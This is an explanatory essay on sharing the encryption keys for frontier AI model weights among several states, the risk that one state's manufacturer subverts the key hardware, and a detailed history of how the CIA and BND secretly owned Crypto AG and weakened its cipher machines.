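# Crypto AG and the risk of subverted cryptographic hardware in multinational key custody

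## Shared keys for AI weights and the hardware that holds them

Key custody determines who holds a secret key and who must agree before anyone uses it. In multinational key custody, several states share that control so that no single government can open whatever the key protects. Researchers have proposed such an arrangement for the most capable AI models. It has a weakness much older than AI, which is that a company from one member state may build the devices that create, store and use the keys. Governments have exploited the manufacturer's position before, most famously through Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned.

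The wish for guaranteed access to AI became less theoretical in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to such models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. One response is for countries to build models together, and AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, sketches a partnership that begins with a few countries sharing costs, access and key decisions. But a shared budget does not settle who physically controls the model, because its weights have to be stored in some country's data centre.

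### Weights, keys and sealed devices

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. They are expensive to produce but can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, or retrain it for another purpose, without the developer's permission. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each is stored in two bytes (developers often use fewer), they would take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

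Encryption scrambles such a file using a procedure that anyone may know and a key that only the intended users have. The key is a string of random bits, commonly 256, and if the procedure is sound, an outsider can do little better than try keys one after another. The secrecy of the whole file then depends on 32 bytes. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a conventional device stores and uses the entire key in one place, where a software bug, an induced fault or a telltale pattern of power consumption can expose it.

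A random number generator supplies the unpredictable bits from which keys are made, and its quality is hard to judge from outside. Suppose the maker designed the hardware to derive every 256-bit key from a hidden starting value of only 40 bits. The keys could pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, but the maker could find any one of them by trying only about a trillion candidates, which is a modest job for modern computers.

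Organisations often keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses keys without revealing them. The user sends in data and gets back a result. Researchers have suggested HSMs for protecting AI models, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists interface specifications for such modules among the standards that rival states might develop jointly. However, the casing that keeps thieves out also makes it hard for the owner to inspect the circuit. A government that buys an HSM can observe what enters and leaves it, but will find it much harder to confirm what happens in between.

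### Dividing a key

Threshold sharing, or t-of-n sharing, splits a key among n holders so that any t of them can use it and fewer than t learn nothing about it. The best-known method, from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and t points fix a curve of degree t − 1.

The number 7 can be shared among three people, so that any two can recover it, by using a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three people receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and read off the 7. One person alone has a single point, and exactly one line passes through that point for each possible secret, so that person can't tell which secret is right. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that the size of a share gives no hint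 either. With a threshold of six, the curve is f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + … + c₅x⁵, where c₀ is the key, the other five coefficients are random, and holder number i receives f(i).

Each share in this method is as large as the secret. Nine shares of a 5.6-terabyte file would take up about 50 terabytes, which is possible but clumsy. It is more practical to encrypt the weights once and split the 32-byte key into shares.

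Sharing a key among several holders protects it only while it is not in use. Ordinary decryption requires the whole key, as Brandão and colleagues point out, so the holders have to rebuild it somewhere. Threshold cryptography removes that step. Each holder computes a partial result from its own share, and only the partial results are combined. In RSA, a common public-key system, the owner signs a message m by raising it to a secret power d. If three holders have shares that add up to d, each can raise m to its own share, and multiplying the three results gives m to the power d without anyone assembling d. The technique is decades old, but standards for it are still at an early stage. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designs for threshold key generation and decryption, among other operations, and NIST scheduled a third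 round of preview talks for September and October. A multinational project that started now would have to choose its scheme before that process finished.

### Forethought's nine founding members

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, applies this kind of sharing to AI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member. Decrypting them would require two-thirds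 of the founding members (six of nine) to agree.

Shared keys are meant to guard against defection by the United States. The note's example is an American seizure of the project's data centres once AGI exists, and half of the computing capacity would be in the United States. For the same reason, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The United States would also hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone and to block major ones, which need a two-thirds majority. But it would be only one of nine keyholders, if each founding member counts once. The encryption would therefore provide much of the restraint on the strongest partner, and it can do so only if the hardware has not been subverted.

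This proposal is exploratory. Forethought presents the note as work in progress on a line of research that the author does not plan to pursue. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and makes the encryption conditional on technical feasibility. In footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author names Shamir's method as one way to split the keys, expresses growing hesitancy about whether an international project is desirable at all, and says the United States might plausibly refuse the kill switches. The proposal does not specify who would build the devices.

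### From random bits to a running model

Suppose industry in one member, the supplier state, builds the hardware or software that the other members use for their keys, and the product is subverted, meaning someone deliberately weakened it and kept the means to exploit the weakness. Whoever did so has opportunities to compromise a key even before it is generated.

A generator with a hidden 40-bit starting value, like the one above, would give the supplier state the key at the first step. To defend against this, each member can contribute a random string, and a device can combine the strings with exclusive-or (which flips a bit of one string wherever the other has a 1). The result is unpredictable as long as one contribution is random and independent of the others. Brandão and colleagues cite this as a scheme that tolerates all but one bad source, though a single absent contributor can halt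 it. Who made the combining device also matters, because a subverted one could discard the contributions and output a string its maker had chosen.

Next, the bits have to be turned into a key. If one device, called the dealer, does this for everyone, it holds the complete key at least briefly, and a dishonest maker could design it to keep a copy. Distributed key generation avoids the dealer by having several parties jointly create a key that none of them ever holds whole.

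A dealer could also be subverted in subtler ways that affect how it splits the key. In a six-of-nine scheme, the dealer should choose five random coefficients for its curve. If a subverted dealer set the four higher-order ones to zero, the curve would become a straight line and any two shares would yield the key. The obvious acceptance test, in which six members combine their shares and check the result, would still succeed. Members would notice the flaw only if they looked for it, for instance by trying two shares. If the maker could predict all five coefficients, the supplier state could recover the key, c₀, from its own share by subtracting the predicted terms from f(i).

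The shares may then sit in nine modules for years. A subverted module could leak its share by radio or hide it in output that looks normal. Cryptographers counter slow theft by replacing all the shares at intervals with fresh ones for the same key, so a thief who has collected three old shares has to start again. This works against an intruder but does little against a maker who built the leak into the module, because the module leaks the fresh share too.

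When a request to decrypt arrives, each government's officials approve or reject it, and their module acts on the decision. The officials rely on the module to show them what they are approving. A dishonest supplier could program it to display a request for a brief safety test while it authorises a full copy, to contribute its share without approval, or to fail when it receives a signal.

The choice of scheme matters most at decryption. If six members send their shares to one machine that rebuilds the key, a subverted machine can store the key during the first lawful decryption, and whoever controls it can then decrypt without the members' approval. Threshold decryption prevents this because it never rebuilds the shared key. It protects the weights less completely, because systems for large files generally use the shared key to unlock a second, ordinary key that encrypts the file itself.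 Both the second key and the decrypted weights appear whole in whichever machine opens the file.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a design in which each approved chip contains a private key, and a model's weights are encrypted so that only those chips can decrypt and run them. The paper warns that physical attack could extract the private keys unless designers harden the chips substantially. A manufacturer that had kept copies of the keys could decrypt the weights without such an attack. Few states could avoid this dependence on the manufacturer by buying chips elsewhere. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of mid-sized AI powers to reduce foreign control, but notes that access to sufficient computing power means, in practice, US-produced processors.

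### The arithmetic of six of nine

With uncompromised hardware, a state that wants to open the weights needs five partners. The owners of Crypto AG called a machine "readable" if they could break its messages. If the supplier state can read c of the other members' modules in this sense, it has c stolen shares as well as its own and needs only 5 − c willing partners. Two readable modules reduce that number to three, and five reduce it to zero, so the supplier state can open the weights alone while the other eight governments still believe that six must agree.

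Compromising five modules would be hard for an outside attacker who has to break into them one at a time, but the number matters much less when the modules share a design. Brandão and colleagues warn that an adversary who discovers a vulnerability common to all the parts might exploit it everywhere with negligible effort, which leaves the system no stronger than one with a single undivided key. A company that supplies all nine modules gets c = 8 from one design decision. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* describes the benefit of threshold schemes as distributing trust across operators, so that none of them is a critical point of failure. Nine governments provide nine operators, but their modules may still all come from one manufacturer.

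The arrangement is even less secure than this arithmetic implies if one central device generates the key from predictable randomness. The supplier state can then recover the weights without any key shares, using only the encrypted file. A state that hosts the project's data centres might well have that file.

Blocking follows a different sum. Decryption fails for everyone once fewer than six modules work, so it takes 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 disabled modules, and any four will do. The supplier state can withhold its own share, in which case three faulty modules in other capitals are enough. Changing the threshold moves the danger around:

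| Members who must agree | Other members' modules the supplier state must read to decrypt alone | Disabled modules that block everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 8 | 1 |

The last two figures in each row add up to nine, so requiring one more signature means an attacker must subvert one more module to decrypt secretly but one fewer to commit sabotage. No row offers protection from a supplier that controls the design of every module.

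### Reading, blocking and false assurance

Secret reading means the supplier state obtains the key, and with it the weights, without the agreement the rules require. It may leave no trace, and the victims cannot reverse it, because a new key does not affect copies of the weights already made. Secret blocking means the supplier state can stop the others from using the key while the failure looks like an accident. The members notice the failure when it happens, but they see only broken equipment, possibly in the middle of a crisis, and have to guess at the cause.

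Members suffer from false assurance when they believe in a safeguard they do not have. The harm begins the day they sign, even if the supplier state never uses its advantage. Under Forethought's plan, members would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. A country might give up its own programme in exchange for one-ninth of the control over a shared model, and find out years later, or never, that its share had controlled nothing. The kill switches carry the same risk, since a switch that does nothing looks the same as a working one until somebody presses it. If the United States were both the strongest member and the supplier state, the protection against American defection would depend on American hardware.

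Few states could build all of these devices themselves, so most would have to decide whether they can rely on key hardware they did not build, and on what evidence. That depends partly on whether buyers have been able to detect subversion in machines they possessed, whether alliances have restrained suppliers, whether testing and certification have caught weak products, and whether any design has removed the need to trust a single maker.

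## How the CIA and BND bought Crypto AG and rigged its machines

Crypto AG sold cipher machines from neutral Switzerland to foreign ministries and armies for more than sixty years, and for nearly fifty of them at least one foreign intelligence service secretly owned the company. Buyers who knew only where the machines came from would have suspected either the wrong government or no government at all.

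Most of the evidence comes from two secret histories leaked to journalists. The CIA's internal historians finished a 96-page account in 2004, and German intelligence officials compiled an oral history in 2008. Miller (2020) described both in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, after a joint investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF. The reporters read all the material, but their source allowed them to publish only excerpts, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of the article, *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. In *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, Kornbluh (2020) urged the CIA to declassify its history. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the most detailed public account, still lists the CIA history as unreleased. Its writers advised the journalists on technical matters.

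The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, obtained its own copy of the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepts the document as authentic but finds the passages on Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes demonstrably false. It saw only some of the German papers. Separate evidence supports the central claim. From autumn 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence learned from its own sources that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The figures for the operation's success are less certain because they come from the agencies that ran it.

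### From a handshake to a licence

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in huge numbers. His friend William Friedman was a leading American codebreaker and later chief cryptologist of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. Around 1950, American codebreakers could read most countries' messages, largely because most countries used Hagelin's machines. Hagelin's next model, the CX-52, had wheels that moved irregularly, which could have left the Americans unable to read those messages.

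In January 1950 Friedman suggested that Hagelin sell only machines whose traffic could be read and let the CIA control sales of the new model, in return for $700,000 and other benefits. American officials distrusted Hagelin and rejected the plan, and a revised version in 1951. Hagelin behaved as if they had agreed. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. Since nobody wrote the bargain down, accounts of when it began differ. The Daily Herald places it at a dinner in Washington in 1951, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives 1953. Hagelin broke the bargain in 1957, when unsold stock was piling up, by quietly selling 347 of the new machines to countries on the American blacklist.

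The CIA put the arrangement in writing in a licensing agreement on 10 November 1960. Hagelin kept his company and could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, but an attached chart governed sales to other countries. Crypto Museum puts his compensation at $600,000 plus $75,000 a year, and the Daily Herald at $855,000 plus $70,000 a year. The basic method was still to keep strong machines away from certain countries. Hagelin persuaded Brazil to exchange its random-tape machines, which are unbreakable if operators handle the tape properly, for a model the NSA could exploit.

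### Hiding the owners

French intelligence approached Hagelin in 1967 with an offer to buy the company jointly with the Germans. He told the CIA, which eventually partnered with the Germans and insisted on excluding the French. On 4 June 1970 the BND bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, and a memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA half the shares. Crypto Museum converts the price to about $7 million. The Daily Herald gives $5.75 million, which fits better with the 1970 exchange rate of a little over four francs to the dollar.

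The CIA and BND relied on bearer shares to hide their purchase. Such shares belong to whoever holds the certificates, so a sale puts no new name in a register. A Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, and a second Liechtenstein entity, set up by the law firm Marxer and Goop, posed as the holding company's owner. Each intermediary behind these two entities knew only the next one. The law firm believed the true owner was a German trust company, which in turn believed it was acting for a West German federal property office. That office handed the ownership papers to the BND, which signed half over to the CIA without telling the trust company.

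Marxer and Goop did not discuss clients' affairs with outsiders. The BND history describes the firm's annual fee as payment "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". Swiss federal police questioned 21 people in 1994 but could not establish who owned Crypto AG.

The electronics company Siemens provided a second layer of cover. The BND had wanted Siemens to buy a real half-share, but the company withdrew in December 1969 and agreed to a smaller role. It gave Crypto AG an external advisory board in exchange for five per cent of sales, and was prepared to claim ownership if anyone pressed the question. The claim would have been believable because it explained visible links between the companies, such as Siemens's advice on designs and a Siemens manager, Heinz Wagner, becoming chief executive in 1976. The CIA and BND intended even French and Swedish intelligence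 to think that Siemens was the owner.

### Doctored manuals and predictable wheels

In a mechanical cipher machine, rotating wheels determine how far to shift each letter along the alphabet. The receiver sets an identical machine the same way to produce the same series of shifts, called the keystream, and reverses them. The method is weak if the keystream repeats. A codebreaker who finds two passages encrypted with the same shifts can subtract one from the other, which cancels the shifts and leaves the difference between the two original texts. The codebreaker can then often recover both texts by guessing likely words.

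The settings determine how soon the keystream repeats. Suppose a simple machine has two wheels, one with 25 positions and one with 26, and both advance one position per letter. They return to their starting point together after 650 letters, the smallest number divisible by both 25 and 26. If the user replaces the 26-position wheel with a 30-position wheel, the cycle drops to 150 letters, even though a larger wheel seems like an improvement.

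The CX-52 was far more complicated, but a user could still set it up with a short cycle by accident. Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* explains that doctored manuals deliberately led customers to short cycles through their instructions for "proper" use. Because the weakness came from the instructions, a suspicious government could have taken its machine apart and found nothing wrong with it. The NSA and CIA agreed in the early 1960s to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of what was safe.

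The trick failed with any customer who ignored the manual, so Peter Jenks, an NSA cryptologist, built the weakness into the machine. His modified version, the CX-52M, always produced a long cycle, but its wheels moved in a pattern that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised it as the more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers. The advertising was partly true because the CX-52M did remove the short cycles, and an expert who tested for that well-known fault would have recommended buying it.

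### How a shift register can look random

By the mid-1960s Crypto AG had to move to electronics or lose business to makers whose machines the NSA couldn't read. The electronic counterpart of a cipher wheel is the shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the leftmost bit leaves as output, the others move one place left, and a fixed rule fills the empty cell on the right. In this four-cell example, the rule adds the two leftmost bits and writes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even:

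| Step | Cells | Output | New bit on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1, which then repeats. It looks quite random for such a small register. It has eight 1s and seven 0s, and if you write the fifteen bits around a circle, every four-bit pattern except 0000 appears exactly once. Each extra cell can roughly double the length of the cycle, so a register with 100 cells can run for about 10³⁰ steps before repeating.

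The register's output is also easy to predict. Four bits in a row show what all the cells contain, so anyone who also knows the rule can calculate every later bit. An outsider who knows only that there are four cells needs eight bits. The unknown rule can be written as a, b, c, d, where each letter is 1 if the rule counts that cell and 0 if it doesn't. In the output, 1000 is followed by 1, so a is 1. Next, 0001 is followed by 0, so d is 0. Then 0010 is followed by 0, so c is 0, and 0100 is followed by 1, so b is 1. The rule is therefore "add the two leftmost bits". For registers of this type, twice as many bits as cells is always enough, so 200 bits would reveal the rule of the 100-cell register despite its enormous cycle. A codebreaker can obtain these bits by guessing part of a message, such as a standard form of address, and comparing it with the encrypted version.

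Designers try to defeat this algebra by combining several registers, but the way they combine them can hide a different weakness. Imagine three registers of 20 cells, where the third determines at each step whether the machine outputs the bit from the first or the second. The output is evenly balanced between 0s and 1s, but it matches the first register three-quarters of the time, because it matches whenever the third selects the first, and by chance in half of the remaining cases. A codebreaker can try the million or so starting positions of the first register alone and keep the one that matches the output 75 per cent of the time, then do the same for the second and work out the third. That takes around three million trials, compared with about a billion billion for searching all three together.

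This is a textbook weakness, and Jenks's designs were probably subtler. In its article *H-460*, Crypto Museum still asks readers for a detailed description of the circuit in Crypto AG's first electronic machine. The Daily Herald reports that Jenks wanted the output to look endless but repeat at intervals short enough for NSA computers to find, while Crypto Museum describes a sequence that was more or less predictable. In either case, the NSA designed the part of the H-460 that encrypted messages.

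The machine was a poor product at first. The NSA delivered its design in March 1965, but Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics. The Italian Army received 82 machines in 1970 and returned them all because temperature changes and shaking made the circuits fail. Siemens helped to redesign the machine, and Crypto AG released it again in 1972. Its users entered a main key of 25 letters, which allows about 2¹¹⁷ combinations. That is far too many for anyone to try, but the NSA had designed a way around the search. When Italy and Egypt complained in 1976, the NSA supplied a stronger circuit whose messages it could still read with more effort.

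The NSA generally weakened a cipher just enough for its supercomputers to break, assuming that nobody else had such computers. This was risky because German codebreakers, who had no comparable computer until 1985, did as well as the NSA by writing better programs, according to Crypto Museum. Cuba could probably read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and it gave its analysis to East Germany in 1988. A customer using one of these machines was therefore exposed to more governments than the two that had rigged it.

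### From circuits to software

The HC-500 series, released in 1977, ran an NSA algorithm as a program on a Motorola microprocessor. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-530*, about the briefcase model in the series, describes two versions of the algorithm. NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland were supposed to get the unreadable version, and all other nations the readable one. The Americans later moved several allies to the readable list despite German objections.

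Software made this kind of discrimination easy. Machines for different customers could share a case, a keyboard and a processor, and differ only in the program. When the agencies needed to change the pocket model's algorithm in 1979, a technician had to replace three memory chips on the circuit board. A government that tested a friendly country's machine and found it secure would therefore have learned little about whether its own machine was secure.

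### Getting the designs past the engineers

Nearly all of Crypto AG's staff believed they worked for an ordinary company. Its cryptographers expected to design the algorithms themselves, so the agencies needed a credible explanation for designs that came from outside. The German cipher authority, the ZfCh, sent its designs through the Siemens advisory board. The Americans used a cover company called Intercom Associates, whose consultants came from the NSA and CIA. They advised Crypto AG directly and passed NSA algorithms to the American electronics company Motorola, which built them into equipment for Crypto AG. Motorola's chief executive knew the work was for US intelligence but believed Siemens owned Crypto AG.

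This did not fool the engineers for long. In 1979, Jürg Spörndli found that he could break the HC-500 machines if he knew 100 characters of a message. Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials had considered "too bright to remain unwitting", designed an algorithm so strong that the officials feared they could not read it. By the time they found out, it was already going into 50 machines, which Crypto AG sold to banks to keep them away from governments. Wagner dismissed the head of research, Peter Frutiger, in 1977 after Frutiger repaired weak machines for Syria. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with it, and had left by choice. Wagner once told a few researchers that the company was not entirely free to act as it wished. They took this to mean that the German government had imposed restrictions, and the partial confession seems to have quietened them.

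The CIA and BND decided they needed someone inside the company whom its engineers would respect. Swedish intelligence suggested Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor who worked on cryptology. In 1979 he travelled to Munich for what looked like a job interview with Crypto AG and Siemens, where a BND officer took him aside and told him who really owned the company. He agreed to join on the spot.

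Widman became scientific adviser and reported directly to the chief executive. Every six weeks he secretly met NSA and ZfCh specialists, agreed on the next designs with them, and presented the plans to the engineers as his own work. He also re-engineered the strong algorithms his colleagues had written, and had to justify the changes to them. He could do this because nobody in the company had the standing to overrule him.

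According to the BND history, the partners required any weakness in a rigged algorithm to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found it anyway, easy to pass off as a programming fault or human error. A customer who discovered a flaw would therefore struggle to show that anyone had put it there. Widman's replacement algorithm for the HC-500 series, released in 1981, withstood an advanced version of the attack that Spörndli had found, but according to Crypto Museum it was just as readable as the old one.

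### How much the agencies could read

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the cipher messages it intercepted, according to figures that Crypto Museum takes from the leaked papers. Without the operation, it would have read an estimated 29 per cent or less. If both numbers are right, Crypto AG accounted for roughly half of the NSA's success against encrypted messages. The agency could count the messages it read, but the 29 per cent is a guess about which machines customers would have bought instead and how well those would have resisted codebreaking.

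Around 1980, the share of intercepted traffic that the NSA could read varied greatly by type of machine. It was 82 per cent for Hagelin's original mechanical machines, 50 per cent for the CX-52, and 96 per cent for electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival that refused to cooperate, it was about 7 per cent. Gretag's machines were also electronic and from roughly the same period as the influenced ones, which suggests that governments could have bought much stronger protection at the time from another Swiss company.

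Crypto AG's market share is less certain. Crypto Museum calls it the preferred supplier to 80 to 90 per cent of the world market. Counts of its customers range from over sixty countries in the account by Dobson and colleagues to more than 120 in the Daily Herald. The Daily Herald also reports that Crypto AG machines at times accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, but that figure measures the company's value to the agency and is weak evidence of its share of sales.

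### The partners separate

Owning half the company did not guarantee the Germans full knowledge of its machines. In 1972 the NSA refused to tell the ZfCh how to break the H-460, arguing that the design predated the purchase. The NSA agreed to discuss it the next year, but only informally and with no written record.

In December 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half of Crypto AG. Profits had dried up by the early 1990s, Iran's arrest of a company salesman in 1992 had made exposure more likely, and a reunified Germany had more to lose with its European neighbours. A valuation put the price at $17.1 million, and on 30 June 1994 the bearer shares passed to the CIA, again without the Liechtenstein lawyers' knowledge. The agreement entitled Germany to keep receiving intelligence. The CIA says it honoured this, but a BND officer says the Americans soon changed some of the algorithms so that the Germans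 could no longer read them. Widman, who retired in January 1995, had seen joint ownership as a way for the two agencies to keep each other honest, and was uneasy about what a single owner would do.

The CIA history covers little after that, although it describes the operation as alive and well at the turn of the century. The Daily Herald cites current and former officials as saying that the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018 for an estimated $50 million to $70 million in total. Several managers bought the Swiss part of the business, which now supplies only the Swiss government. The Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the brand and the international accounts, and said he never learned who the shareholders were. When the story broke in February 2020, more than a dozen countries were still using Crypto AG's products.

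## What Crypto AG's customers noticed and why most stayed

Many of Crypto AG's customers employed their own codebreakers, and several customers discovered that their machines were weak. They usually complained to the company, which gave them an improved algorithm that the NSA could still break. Crypto Museum has the fullest account of these disputes, but it relies on the leaked CIA and BND papers, so it mostly describes the customers as the agencies saw them.

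### Complaints and replacements

After the Italians and Egyptians complained about the H-460 in 1976, Crypto AG refitted their machines with new circuits. Each customer received a different circuit, identified by an extra digit in the model number (H-4603, H-4604 and so on). Customers probably saw a private algorithm as a favour, but it also made it harder for two suspicious governments to pool what they had learned.

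Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, which encrypted teleprinter messages as they were sent. According to Crypto Museum's *T-450*, the Egyptians had used it for high-level messages during the Camp David peace talks that year. Shortly afterwards they told Crypto AG's head of research, who was in Cairo on a routine visit, that all shift registers were bad and so was the T-450. In a panic he offered them the newer CRT-320, which was secure, but the NSA made him withdraw the offer. Meanwhile Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who knew nothing of the agencies' role, repaired the T-450 so well that the NSA couldn't break it. Dave Frasier, a cryptologist at the NSA, quickly designed a weaker repair. After an argument inside the company, the head of research took Frasier's version to Cairo and presented it as his own.

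One passage in Crypto Museum dates Spörndli's repair to 1967. That must be an error, because the T-450 went on sale in 1969 and the rest of the account places the dispute in 1978.

In late November 1978, Yugoslav specialists showed two visiting Crypto AG employees a working method for breaking the MCC-314, a bulk encryption machine that Germany's ZfCh had weakened. Two NSA experts flew to Frankfurt the next month with a suitable replacement and were shocked to learn that the company's engineers had already given the Yugoslavs their own fix. The dates are again uncertain. Crypto Museum also says that Peter Frutiger, the head of research until March 1977, repaired the same machine in 1974 after Austria and Yugoslavia had found a weakness, so either the Yugoslavs broke it twice or one of the dates is wrong.

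The HC-500 series caused the most alarm because it was the company's flagship, with more than 1,700 machines sold in two years. Its NSA designer had meant the algorithm to last at least twenty years. In February 1979, Spörndli showed that 100 known characters were enough to break it, and Frasier prepared another repair. But in June the Argentine Navy also found the weakness and summoned the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military government was murdering dissidents by throwing them out of aircraft over the sea, and Wagner was afraid of being killed the same way. He immediately offered the NSA's repair.

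The navy accepted it but, according to Crypto Museum, really wanted to use the weakness against neighbouring countries and wanted Crypto AG to promise not to warn them. Argentina therefore knew that the company would leave other customers exposed if it had a reason to, but continued to trust its own machines.

Argentina kept trusting Crypto AG even after the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain read Argentine messages with Dutch help. When the Argentines found out, they called in Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician whom the agencies had placed inside the company. He blamed two voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and one from the American firm Datotek. Both were analogue devices of a notoriously insecure kind, so the explanation was plausible. He said that the HC-500 machines were digital and that nobody had broken them. After a long debate the Argentines believed him and kept buying from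 the company.

### What the engineers found

The company's own staff had better access than any customer, and their discoveries worried the agencies more. Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired in early 1978, broke the HC-500 algorithm even after the NSA had repaired it. She also designed a secure algorithm for the HC-740, a data encryption machine. The NSA developed a replacement chip to make its encryption readable, but units with her algorithm had already gone to banks.

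Frutiger's most serious offence, in the agencies' view, concerned the CSE-280, a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army. Each call opened with a short signal that synchronised the two devices, and the ZfCh's design hid the secret key in that signal. An eavesdropper who knew where to look needed no codebreaking. Crypto Museum describes the CSE-280 as the only Crypto AG device with such a simple weakness, and the Syrians found it. Frutiger gave them a secure algorithm, and the NSA found out in late 1976. The NSA and CIA still opposed his dismissal the following March because they feared what a resentful former employee might do.

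Frutiger later told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that he had cooperated with the agencies and then left by choice, for reasons of conscience. He seems to have known about the operation by the time he left. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned Crypto AG and ordered it to weaken machines for export. Frutiger's claim to have cooperated is harder to reconcile with the repair for Syria, unless he changed his mind. It is unclear whether he resigned, as he says, or was fired, as the CIA says.

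His accusation led the Swiss army's signals office to propose obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, and in 1982 it got one that belonged to a neighbouring country. Although the office had state experts, the machine itself and a specific accusation from the former head of the research department, it reported a year later that it could neither prove nor finally refute the charge. The circuit did not match the description in the user manual, which kept the suspicion alive, but the mismatch could also have been a mistake. The office then began checking Switzerland's own machines, and no criminal investigation followed.

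### Why the repairs satisfied customers

A customer that had found a flaw could test the replacement machine by repeating the attack that worked on the old one. The attack would fail because each repair made the machine stronger, but finding one flaw gave the customer no way to find the next.

Widman discussed the weaknesses openly with customers, telling them that the algorithms dated from before his time and that he would now fix them. A supplier that admits a fault and fixes it promptly is normally a good one, and most customers concluded that Crypto AG was one.

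Leaving was also harder than it looked. When Chile threatened to switch to Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence. He could safely say this because the NSA helped decide which licences were approved and would back him up. He also promised Chile an algorithm of its own, and Chile stayed. Egypt eventually left for the Austrian company Mils Electronic, which the BND and later the CIA also controlled. How far this affected Mils's products is unclear, since most used a method that is unbreakable if handled properly. Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers under Western control. The Swiss firm Gretag was one of only two known exceptions, and the agencies fought it by cutting Crypto AG's prices and running smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment.

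Iraq found a more reliable way to leave Crypto AG. Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and the company lost most of its Iraqi market. This suited a government with money and engineers, although building a cipher machine at home removes the foreign supplier without guaranteeing a good design.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Iran had heard the rumours about Crypto AG for years and had questioned the company's salesman, Hans Bühler, about them. It kept using the machines, and in 1988 the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, or 80 to 90 per cent of the country's traffic. In March 1992 Bühler flew to Tehran for a planned six-day trip, and the Iranians arrested him for spying and bribery, among other things.

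Iran may have made the arrest without knowing that the equipment was rigged. The charges never mentioned rigging, and the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted a hostage to exchange for an Iranian whom Switzerland was holding over the murder of a former Iranian prime minister. Iran set bail at $1 million, which Crypto AG could not raise. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House overruled it, and the BND secretly paid the whole sum.

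Bühler, who had known nothing about the company's owners, came home in January 1993 badly traumatised. He began to accuse Crypto AG in public, and the company dismissed him in March, although the agencies would have preferred to keep him close. A year later he correctly said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the firm.

These accusations did more damage than any customer's codebreakers had. The Washington Post, drawing on the CIA's history, reported that at least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran was not among them and resumed buying almost immediately. According to Crypto Museum, it was still using the T-450 in 2003, even though Iraq had broken Iranian T-450 messages in the 1980s, with Soviet help, because operators sent several messages on the same key.

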